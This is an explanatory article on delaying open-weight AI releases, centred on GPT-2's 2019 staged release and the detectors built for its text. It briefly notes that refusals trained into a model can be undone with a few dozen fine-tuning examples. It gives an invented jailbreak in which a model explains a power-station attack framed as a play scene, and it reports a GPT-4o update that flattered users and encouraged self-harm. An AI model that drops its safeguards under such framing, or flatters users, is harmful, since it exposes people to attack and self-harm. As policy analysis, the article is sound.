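# Delaying open-weight release until after a period of closed deployment

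## What it means to publish a model's weights late

A company that has trained a large AI model can keep it on its own servers and answer users' requests, or post it online for anyone to download. Some developers do the first and then, days, months or a year later, the second. OpenAI made the practice widely known in 2019, when it held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for about nine months. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, did something similar in 2026 with GLM-5.3. The usual reason for the delay is safety. Nobody can take back a published model, so the delay gives the developer a last chance to find problems before release and gives everyone else time to prepare.

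A model's *weights* are a very large file of numbers, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as the parameters that define how the model behaves. Training sets their values, at great expense. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer, or change it by training it a little further on examples of their own choosing (*fine-tuning*). An *open-weight release* means publishing the weights, with or without the training data and code. Most releases omit the data and code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. *Beyond the Binary* avoids the phrase "open source" for that reason.

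In *closed deployment*, the developer keeps the weights, and users reach the model through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to the developer's servers and get an answer back. The *closed period* is the time between the first outside access to a model and the publication of the model's weights. *Staged release* is a broader term for releasing a model in steps, by size, group of users or form of access, with time between the steps.

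Few developers of open models have reported releasing weights only after a period of closed deployment. For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the technical reports of ten of the most-downloaded language models of 2025 and found no mention of staged deployment. They caution that developers may have done more than they reported.

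### What changes on publication

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats access as a spectrum, from models that only a company's own staff can use to models with public weights, data and code. It places the critical boundary where the weights become public.

One reason is that the developer stops seeing what people do with the model. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. With the weights, those groups could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI could not have seen what they were doing. OpenAI has a stake in this argument because it earns much of its money from hosted access, but the mechanism is hard to dispute.

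The developer also loses the power to withdraw a bad version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot roll back in this way. A developer can take down the download page, which may slow the spread. It can also publish a corrected version, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the correction reaches only those who choose to adopt it.

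Some safeguards are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave them off. Others are trained into the weights, so that the model refuses certain requests. These are only slightly harder to remove. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) reported that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current methods. People who want to misuse the model don't all need the skill to do this, because one competent team can remove the refusals and upload the result for everyone else.

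Developers publish weights anyway because the benefits are large. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to anyone. Researchers can study its internal workings, speakers of small languages can adapt it, and security teams can use it without needing a provider's permission. A closed period postpones these benefits, so a delay that achieves nothing leaves people worse off.

### Four dates

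The word "release" can mean several different events, which makes claims about delay hard to compare. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, recommends recording four dates for each model:

1. the day the developer announces it;
2. the day outsiders can first use it on the developer's servers;
3. the day the weights become available;
4. the day a given user can really run them.

People often forget the fourth date, which differs from user to user and depends partly on their hardware. The Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, opened hosted access the same day and published the weights eleven days later. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for such models. For a national laboratory, the third and fourth dates may nearly coincide, but a small hospital may have to wait until somebody makes a smaller derivative.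 By contrast, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Hardware therefore adds a further delay after publication, for both attackers and defenders. Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from the very largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, which is somewhat reassuring about petty criminals but not about states.

### What a wait could buy

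The most modest purpose of a closed period is to find and fix faults in the model while the developer still controls every copy. Large numbers of users try things that no tester thought of. A few weeks of heavy use may be enough, provided the developer monitors that use.

But some fixes made during the closed period stop working once the weights are published. A filter on the developer's servers doesn't protect anyone who runs the weights elsewhere. Better refusals do carry over, but others can remove them by fine-tuning the model. The strongest known defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute found this more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. But developers have to do this before they train the model. If a developer learns during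 the closed period that its model can give dangerous information about pathogens, it has to train another model, accept the risk or withhold the weights.

It is also unclear how much the developer can learn from users who know they are on someone else's server. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines proposes a partial remedy, which is to let people fine-tune the model on the developer's machines before publication, where the developer can still monitor them and revoke access. Casper and colleagues add that a developer using this step as a rehearsal for publication will typically not want to restrict the training data that users bring, because the point is to see the misuse that would follow publication.

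A more ambitious purpose is to build defences in the world outside. The clearest case is software, where a model that is good at finding security flaws can help the people who maintain a program find them before an attacker does. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Oracle's Gambit* that, after detecting a flaw, defenders must write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only to find the flaw and make a working exploit. *Hardening* here means protection that is in place and working, so it begins only when users have installed the patch. Landolt and colleagues use about 63 days as the average time to remediate a flaw in the software sector. The security industry's norm is to keep a newly found flaw private for 90 days while the vendor repairs it, with a possible 30 more.

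Hardening one program against one flaw takes a few months, but biological defences look much slower. OpenAI mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA and better public-health surveillance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, lists stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics. Such measures depend on budgets, factories and probably new laws, so a six-month wait seems unlikely to be long enough for much of this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related harms.

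Finally, a developer can wait until anyone can download an equally capable model, since publishing one more then adds little risk. This is a test of *marginal risk*, which the US telecommunications agency NTIA defines as the additional risk that widely available weights introduce, compared with closed models or with other technologies. Thinking Machines used this test when it published its model Inkling, having concluded that the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The test has a known weakness, which is that small additions accumulate. Tse and colleagues warn that each release in a series can look acceptable compared with the last while the total risk rises a great deal.

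How long it takes for an equivalent model to appear depends on competitors. In 2026, British government testers put open models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Unlike a patch to a computer, an equivalent model doesn't make anyone safer, though it does reduce the developer's own contribution to the danger. If anything, it makes people less safe, because it gives attackers a *substitute*, meaning any other model, copy or leak that lets them do what the withheld weights would have let them do.

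### Open to the public, or to defenders only

Two closed periods of equal length can have very different effects, depending on who can use the model during them. With a public API, attackers have access from the first day, but under supervision: the model refuses some requests, and the developer can ban accounts. Attackers can try to get around the refusals through prompting or, as Commey notes, buy access through intermediaries. Whether defenders gain any advantage over attackers during such a period depends on how well the supervision works.

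The alternative is to give only selected defenders access. Anthropic did this on April 7, 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave chosen organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This creates a *head start*, a period when defenders can use a capability that attackers cannot yet use freely. Landolt and colleagues argue from a mathematical model that the gap between the two sides protects people, and that giving both the same tool at once leaves defenders no better off because the attacker's path is shorter.

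The main drawback of a head start is that somebody has to choose who gets it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that external researchers had no access to Mythos and could work only with public models, and that firms in China and Russia could not obtain it at any point. Software from an excluded firm may run on a great many computers. According to Commey, the chosen defenders must also deploy their protection both before the public release and before attackers obtain a substitute elsewhere.

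A developer can combine the two arrangements. Thinking Machines recommends a similar approach, in which the developer first offers limited access, then gives the public monitored access, and then publishes the weights if the evidence supports doing so.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a model called Heron that is good at finding software flaws and too large to run on an ordinary computer. The developer plans a six-month closed period with a public API.

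| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 12 | The developer announces Heron |
| February 1 | Anyone can use Heron through the API |
| July 1 | A competitor publishes the weights of a model of equal ability and size |
| August 1 | The developer publishes Heron's weights |
| November 1 | A volunteer publishes a compressed Heron that runs on one graphics card |

In February, users discover that Heron will explain how to attack a power station if they ask for the explanation as a scene in a play. The developer retrains the model, and by the middle of March the trick no longer works. The weights published in August include this repair, but anyone determined to remove it can do so the same day.

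Defences in the world take longer to arrive, and they arrive one at a time. On February 20 the maintainers of a popular web server use Heron to find a serious flaw. They ship a patch on April 1, and if installation takes about nine weeks, most machines have it by early June. In June they find a second flaw, and they ship that patch on July 15. At the same pace, most machines don't have the second patch until the middle of September, well after the weights are published.

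The real deadline, however, is July 1, not August 1, because that is when well-equipped attackers get the competitor's weights and can search the same web server unmonitored. By then the first flaw has been fixed, but the second is still open on every machine. Publishing Heron in August adds almost no further risk, and the developer can truthfully say so. Its six-month wait kept freely usable weights of this quality away from attackers for five months.

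Suppose the developer had admitted only the maintainers of important software for the first two months and opened the API on April 1. The first patch would have shipped on the day attackers first got any access to Heron, monitored or not. Under the original plan, an attacker could have asked Heron about the same web server on February 1, nineteen days before the maintainers found the flaw, and only the developer's monitoring could have stopped them. The outcome for the second flaw is the same under both plans, because its patch came two weeks after the competitor's release. Attackers who own only a single graphics card still miss their chance to exploit the second flaw, because they have to wait until November, when most machines have the patch.

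## GPT-2 in 2019: a nine-month staged release

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of four models that continue whatever text a user gives them. The largest had 1.5 billion weights, or *parameters*, and could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it usually needed a few tries. OpenAI published the smallest model that day but withheld the other three, releasing them over the next nine months.

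| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August 20 | 774 million | A model contract for sharing unreleased models with partners |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI made the last release 264 days after announcing GPT-2, but it had set out no such schedule in February. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the release decision an experiment and promised only to discuss it again in six months. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in a May update. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, gives the rationale that time between releases lets people analyse risks and benefits as the models get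 larger.

GPT-2 is an imperfect precedent for deploying a closed model before releasing its weights, because it had no public API. OpenAI instead released progressively larger open models, hoping to learn from the smaller ones how people might misuse a large one. Anyone could download each size once it was released and use it without OpenAI seeing how, while only people OpenAI had chosen could use the larger sizes that were still unreleased.

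### What OpenAI feared and what it did with the time

OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could foresee: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts produced automatically, and automated spam and phishing. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, reconstructs the decision from interviews with OpenAI staff and other researchers. One senior employee, whom he calls Cameron, remembered generating fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and being startled by how good it was. People had already told him not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018.

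OpenAI staged the release partly out of fear of misuse. Cameron also wanted OpenAI to break visibly with the habit of publishing everything, while the stakes were still low. OpenAI also wanted to speak before Google did. In January 2019, Google researchers had described writing realistic long articles as an exciting application of a related design, and Cameron expected Google to publish such models in the usual way.

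OpenAI acknowledged in February 2019 that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to reduce the number who might do so at first and to give the field more time for discussion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. ("Foundation models" is a later name for large models that others adapt to many tasks.)

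Four universities did much of the outside work. Cornell studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output. OpenAI also talked to other developers. In March it helped the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and campaign groups, host a dinner to discuss whether corporate laboratories should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them, but the guests didn't agree.

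According to Shevlane, a member of OpenAI's policy team warned Cameron in April that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about release. Four partners could not do enough research to fix this, and OpenAI had picked all four. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly because auditors may otherwise fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Nine months was also short for this kind of work. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), stages have no standard length, and substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

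### What the monitoring found

In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI could observe only what people did or said publicly, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The finding also covers only the three smaller models. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as the generated text became more reliable and coherent, as it did with the larger models.

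The Middlebury researchers tested whether extremists could use GPT-2 if they tried. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and found that the models could produce propaganda for each. So the lack of visible misuse did not mean that misuse was impossible. Extremists may not have heard of the model, may have lacked the skill to use it, or may have found it easier to write their own propaganda. The first two reasons would not last, and nothing OpenAI published in November showed which reasons applied.

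In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell survey had judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said findings like this made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November, it cited a second Cornell survey as a reason to release the largest model. Readers gave that model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the model released in August. But the earlier 355-million model had scored 6.07, so most of the increase had come with the August release.

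### Who rebuilt the model

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The actual length of the delay depended on what those groups did with their copies.

Several other developers held back their own models. Hugging Face, a company known for its open-source work, trained its own version of GPT-2 and said it would publish nothing larger than OpenAI had. One person there told Shevlane that publishing would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. The Israeli company AI21 thought the danger of fake news was overstated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for its colleagues. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the training code without the weights. Cameron attributed that to fear of bad publicity.

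In late May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced Grover, a similar model built to write fake news so that the team could study how to detect it. They withheld the largest version from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email, vetting them largely by looking up their names on Google. They also published their training code, which later proved important.

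Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, caused the most public alarm. In June he announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 and would publish it on July 1 unless somebody changed his mind. He had used roughly 200 hours of his own time and free computing from Google, which Shevlane says Leahy valued at about $43,000. OpenAI staff spoke with him for an hour about the model's dangers but didn't convince him. He changed his mind at once after hearing a different argument from Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris granted that this model would probably do little harm, but said that somebody would eventually build a dangerous one, and that researchers needed to be used to respecting each other's caution by then.

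Leahy kept very little from the public by withholding his copy of GPT-2. It turned out to be weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had published, according to *the hacker learns to trust*, an online discussion of the episode. Leahy answered in his *Addendum* that the copy might still help somebody build a better one, and that publishing it would undercut his message whatever its quality.

The delay effectively ended on August 22, when two master's students at Brown University put the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 online, two days after OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the computing cost of training the copy at about $50,000, which Google again covered. The students had no previous experience with language models and started from Grover's published code. By the usual measure of how well a model predicts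 text, their copy was generally slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users specify the kind of text they wanted, such as posts in the style of a conspiracy forum. Critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to propagandists, but CTRL was easier to steer.

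Anyone willing to use a close substitute therefore waited 189 days instead of 264. Shevlane estimates that a malicious user was delayed by about four to seven months and calls the staged release a partial success. OpenAI kept to its plan for another 75 days after the Brown release, saying it wanted to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release. That reason makes sense for an experiment in procedure, but the extra weeks could have kept very little from attackers. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to publish.

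### Rehearsal or false alarm

Supporters of the delay mostly defended it as practice. Cameron argued that if the field did not change its habits "when it will seem like a big joke", it would not be ready five years later, when it mattered. On this view, it hardly matters whether GPT-2 itself was dangerous. The delay also did little harm, since researchers could use smaller versions from the first day. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, told MIT Technology Review that it had been "a useful experiment", though OpenAI was a member of the Partnership.

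OpenAI could also point to results. Companies that disagreed with its assessment of the risk still waited, and Leahy changed his mind because of the precedent he might set. OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It had worried about surveillance, but during the staged release it learned that people were also using CLIP to steer image-generating programs, a use it had not thought much about.

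Many language researchers thought OpenAI was raising a false alarm. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised the largely negative academic reaction. Academics said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract press coverage. GPT-2 had improved the record on one standard test of text prediction only from 18.3 to 17.48 (lower is better). But a small gain on such a test can accompany a large change in the text a reader sees, and GPT-2's long passages were clearly better than anything before them. Others compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which people had learned to live with. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, replied that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media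 for the truth.

Later events mostly supported the sceptics on the narrow question of whether GPT-2 was dangerous. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) noted that by then anyone could train a comparable model for about $20, and that much larger ones were freely available. He was introducing an essay by Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team in 2019. Clark compared the episode to stock trading, where it is much easier to be right about what will happen than about when.

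The more damaging objection came from Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, who argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. The history of the copies partly supports him. Grover's lead author told Shevlane that his colleagues had applied to OpenAI for access and that OpenAI had offered them a demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights. They decided that they couldn't do their research that way and built their own model. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 but couldn't get it, and they built their copy on Grover's code. If OpenAI had given researchers more access, the substitute that ended its delay might have come later.

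Shevlane agrees that narrow access weakened the release, but he doubts that sharing a model always helps defenders more than attackers. The main defence that researchers proposed was a detector, and even a good one protects nobody unless websites are willing to run it.

Neither side can show that the delay prevented any harm. Nobody found attacks with the smaller models, and none are known to have followed the release of the largest copies that autumn, so there is no basis for estimating how many attacks a delay might have stopped. The cooperation of 2019 is also weak evidence that others would wait if a model were really dangerous. Hugging Face and AI21 gave up little by waiting a few months for something they expected to get anyway. A company with a valuable product, or a government that wants a weapon, would give up far more by waiting.

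As a rehearsal, the staged release had mixed influence. Google and Microsoft quietly withheld the weights of some text generators in 2020, but few developers of open models have since reported staging their releases. OpenAI itself changed course with its next model, GPT-3, which it put behind an API in 2020. This let far more outsiders use the model under supervision. One of OpenAI's policy staff described this to Shevlane as "unfinished business from GPT-2".

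## Detection research during the GPT-2 release

Researchers proposed *detectors* as a defence against GPT-2. These programs estimated whether a machine had written a given text, but most did not check whether the text was true. A perfect detector of this kind would have flagged the local sports and election reports written by the Washington Post's Heliograf program along with any machine-written propaganda.

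Researchers usually tested a detector on equal numbers of human and machine texts, so random guessing would score 50%. For GPT-2, the human half often came from WebText, the collection of web pages OpenAI had trained the model on. That made the test harder, since GPT-2 had learned to imitate this kind of writing.

### How the detectors worked

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a separate rule picks one. The simplest rule draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities. This occasionally produces a very unlikely word, which can make the rest of the passage less coherent, so users often restrict the choice. *Top-k sampling* allows only the k most probable words, with k often set at 40. *Nucleus sampling* allows the smallest set of most probable words whose combined probability reaches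 a chosen total, such as 96%. Each rule leaves statistical traces that a detector can use.

The cheapest approach is to count words. In May 2019, OpenAI published 250,000 texts from each size of GPT-2 with unrestricted sampling and another 250,000 with top-k sampling, so that anyone could train a detector. Clark, Radford and Wu, who worked at OpenAI, trained a simple classifier on the frequencies of single words and word pairs. Its accuracy depended on the size of the model and on the sampling rule:

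| GPT-2 model (parameters) | Unrestricted sampling | Top-k sampling (k = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355 million | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774 million | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 74.3% | 92.7% |

Top-k text was easier to detect partly because it contained too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. Accuracy also depended on length, and was about 15% lower on documents of 500 characters.

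*Zero-shot* detection needs no training examples. A language model calculates the probability of the whole text, and the detector compares it with a threshold. When Clark and colleagues used GPT-2 to detect its own top-k output, they got 81.8% right, less than a detector that counted words. Text sampled from GPT-2 without restriction was less probable than human writing, while top-k text was more probable. A defender therefore has to know which sampling method the attacker used before deciding whether a high probability is suspicious.

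*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) helps human readers detect generated text. The tool runs a text through a language model, such as the smallest GPT-2, and colours each word by its rank among the model's predictions: green for the top ten, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. People regularly choose words that the model ranks low, so human writing contains more red and purple than generated text. OpenAI had published a story by the largest GPT-2 about unicorns in the Andes, and GLTR coloured none of the story's generated words purple.

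Gehrmann and colleagues tested the tool with 35 students, who judged five texts without its colour highlighting and then five with it, under a 90-second limit. Accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. The highlighted round always came second, after a short tutorial, so practice may explain part of the gain.

GLTR's colour counts could also feed an automatic classifier, though its success depended heavily on the human texts used for comparison. Gehrmann and colleagues used children's books, newspaper articles and scientific abstracts. Their classifier had a 0.87 probability of ranking a random machine text as more suspicious than a random human one. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues repeated the test in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), using human texts from the same kinds of web pages that GPT-2 was trained on. The probability fell to between 0.52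 and 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

OpenAI's strongest detector was based on RoBERTa, a model that Facebook had published in July 2019. RoBERTa learns by filling in missing words, and people use it to classify text rather than generate it. OpenAI fine-tuned it to distinguish the output of the largest GPT-2 from WebText, and it reached about 95% accuracy.

That figure depended on the training text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports that a detector trained only on top-k text from the largest model scored about 50% on unrestricted text from the same model, no better than guessing. A detector trained on nucleus-sampled text scored 94–97%. Larger models' output was harder to classify, but training on it produced more accurate and robust detectors. A detector trained on the smallest model's nucleus-sampled text scored only 79% on the largest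 model's. As with the simpler methods, longer texts were easier to classify.

### What people noticed

In the Cornell surveys, readers rated GPT-2 articles almost as credible as real New York Times articles. These ratings do not measure detection, because a reader can find an article believable without considering who or what wrote it. They are still relevant to detection, since readers who find a text convincing have little reason to check its origin.

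Cornell's credibility scores rose much more with the 774-million model, released in August, than with the largest, released in November. The word-counting detector's accuracy on unrestricted text followed a similar pattern, falling by almost 12 percentage points between the 355-million and 774-million models and by only another three for the largest.

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used Grover, their fake-news generator, to rewrite articles from propaganda sites. Paid raters found the rewritten versions more trustworthy than the human originals, giving them an average score of 2.42 out of 3, compared with 2.19. The raters were mainly judging whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the result is about style and doesn't show that the articles changed anyone's mind about the subject.

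Ippolito and colleagues asked people directly whether a person or a computer had written a passage. Workers recruited online did no better than chance. University students did better after working through ten examples together, reaching over 70% on the longest passages, which ran to 192 words or pieces of words. Even so, their accuracy depended on the sampling rule, and in a different way from the accuracy of a detector built on BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa:

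| Sampling rule | Students | BERT detector |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 40) | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus (96%) | 77% | 81% |
| Unrestricted | 71% | 79% |

Top-k sampling removes the bizarre words that make readers suspicious, but it also makes common words much too common, a pattern that people miss and a classifier can detect. An attacker who tunes the output to please readers may therefore make it easier for a machine to detect. This is encouraging for defenders only if someone is running a detector. Human judgement and detection software are also poor substitutes for each other.

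### Grover as its own detector

Zellers and colleagues went further, concluding from their experiments that the best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself. They trained several detectors on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human ones, then tested them on new articles. Grover, retrained as a detector, identified the largest Grover model's output with 92% accuracy. The best detector of another design reached 70% in the detailed results, though the paper's summary gives 73%.

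Their explanation is that nucleus sampling excludes the least probable words, some of which a human writer is almost certain to use over a long article. A detector that shares the generator's probabilities can locate this cutoff most precisely, while a detector with different probabilities can only approximate it.

But the 92% figure overstates the value of a shared design, because that detector had 1.5 billion parameters and the others had at most 355 million. At 355 million parameters, Grover scored 79.5% and a GPT-2 detector scored 70.1%, so more than half of the larger Grover's lead came from its size.

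OpenAI disagreed with the conclusion. Its own best detector was based on RoBERTa, which has a different design from GPT-2 and isn't a generator. The two results may be compatible if sharing the generator's design helps a detector more when training examples are scarce. Zellers and colleagues gave their detectors only a few thousand machine-written examples, since a platform facing a new propagandist would have few to learn from. OpenAI could generate as many as it liked.

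The disagreement matters for deciding whether to withhold weights. If the best detector is always the generator itself, keeping the generator private also keeps the best defence private. But if an unrelated model works as well, outsiders need only enough examples of the output to build a detector.

### Why 95% was not enough

Suppose a website receives 10,000 texts a day and machines wrote 100 of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text will catch 95 of the 100. It will also wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human texts, so people wrote 84% of the 590 texts it flags.

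About five in six accusations would then be false, because machine text is rare. The problem doesn't show up in the usual laboratory test, where half of the examples are machine-written. Raising the threshold for flagging text would spare some human writers but let more machine text through.

In August 2019, OpenAI estimated that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. On the same website, 99.9% accuracy would produce about ten false accusations a day alongside the 100 correct ones, and 99.99% would produce about one. When OpenAI published the RoBERTa detector in November, it said that 95% accuracy was too low for the detector to be used alone. It recommended that users combine the detector with human judgement, public education and metadata (information about a text other than its wording, such as which account posted it and when).

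A weak detector is more useful against a source that is already under suspicion. If machines wrote half of the posts from some group of accounts, 95% of the flags on those posts would be correct. An investigator can also look at many posts from the same source. Middlebury Institute researchers studying extremist text similarly found that automatic detection had low accuracy but could still give experts reasonable suspicion that somebody was generating text.

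All these figures apply only when the attacker makes no effort to evade detection, and evading it was fairly easy. After OpenAI fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 to write Amazon reviews, the accuracy of the word-counting detector fell from 92.7% to 70.2%. About half of that drop came from the reviews being shorter than the web pages, and the other 11 points or so came from the fine-tuning. An attacker could also generate many versions of a text, run each through a public detector and post only the ones that passed. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its detector would help people do this.

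### Did defenders need the weights?

OpenAI said in November that it was publishing the largest model's weights "to facilitate detection of outputs". Zellers and colleagues had made a stronger claim, that there would be "little recourse" against attacks if developers kept generators private. The detection work of 2019 is a fair test of this claim because teams had different amounts of access.

GLTR required very little access to GPT-2. It used the smallest model, which OpenAI had published on the first day, and was tested on published samples from the largest. The tool was online by March 8, three weeks after the announcement, when the AI Weirdness blog post *It takes a bot to know one* (2019) described trying it. The post also showed one of the tool's limits. A film review from a different model, which Facebook had trained on Amazon reviews, looked much more human in GLTR's analysis than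 GPT-2's text did.

Published samples were enough to build a far more accurate detector. For *Real or Fake?*, Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at Facebook, used samples from the largest GPT-2 but not its weights. They started from RoBERTa, as OpenAI did, and reached 95% accuracy on the largest model's top-k text and 99% on its unrestricted text. A team outside OpenAI could therefore match OpenAI's detector on plain GPT-2 output using samples that had been public since May and RoBERTa, which had been public since July.

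OpenAI released GPT-2 by size on the premise that defenders could learn from the smaller models, and the same experiments show how much they could have learned from those models alone. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained their detector only on text from the smallest GPT-2, it still scored 90% and 92% on text from the largest under the two sampling rules. With no GPT-2 text in training, it scored 79% and 61%. So the early releases helped people prepare for the later ones, at least for these sampling rules. OpenAI's result for nucleus sampling was less encouraging, at 79% when it trained on the smallest model.

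Zellers and colleagues also found that a weaker model's text helps when examples from the stronger one are scarce. When trained with only a few articles from the largest Grover model, their detector was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Filling out the 5,000-article training set with text from a medium-sized Grover raised accuracy to about 78%, and it approached 92% as more of the articles came from the largest model. They also reported that a detector trained on Grover's news articles, without any by GPT-2, identified news articles by the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy. That result slightly weakens their case for release, although the detector still depended on someone building and sharing Grover.

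The weights were more useful for anticipating what an attacker might change. OpenAI's published samples covered only two sampling rules, and neither was nucleus sampling, which both Grover's developers and OpenAI treated as important. Ippolito and colleagues could study all three rules because they had the weights of the 774-million-parameter model released in August and could generate their own text. They found that detectors trained on text generated with one rule did poorly on text generated with another. With only the published samples, they could have measured this for two rules but not for nucleus sampling.

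Fine-tuning most clearly showed the limits of publishing samples, because an attacker can fine-tune a model on any subject and OpenAI could not publish samples of every result. OpenAI gave the University of Texas access to the full model to study how well detectors worked on fine-tuned versions, and whether a detector built for one model worked on others. Of the four partner projects, this one focused most directly on detection. OpenAI's November report describes the project but gives no results, so it's hard to say what the access achieved. The main evidence from the release on how fine-tuning affected detection is the Amazon experiment, which OpenAI ran itself.

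OpenAI could have met even these needs without publishing the weights. It could have posted samples generated with more sampling rules, let researchers generate text on its servers, or offered hosted fine-tuning, of the kind Thinking Machines now recommends, for work on specialised models. However, OpenAI had no public API in 2019 and had partnership agreements with only a few groups. Publishing the weights was the simplest way to give every researcher the same freedom, but it also gave that freedom to attackers.

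It is less clear that the nine-month wait itself helped detection research. OpenAI could have published its samples in February instead of May, and the word-counting and zero-shot methods would have worked just as well then. The wait did help in one way, by luck. RoBERTa didn't exist when OpenAI announced GPT-2, but by November OpenAI could publish a detector based on it along with the largest weights. If OpenAI had released everything in February, the best detector would have arrived months after the model. Even with the wait, the detector came more than ten weeks after the Brown students' copy went online in August.

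### Detectors outside the laboratory

OpenAI's November report noted that platforms relied on metadata to find abuse. Zellers and colleagues suggested that platforms scan news articles as YouTube scans uploaded videos for pornography, with people checking the results. Gehrmann and colleagues left the task of helping social media moderators to future work. None of the three publications mentions a platform that had deployed a detector for machine-written text before November 2019. A company may have used one without announcing it, but these publications contain no evidence that the delay led to protection on any major site.

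Individuals tried the detection tools. GLTR's demonstration page had 30,000 views in its first month, and its developers said that people had already used it widely to detect generated text. Readers could paste in an article to check it, but this depended on them suspecting that it was generated.

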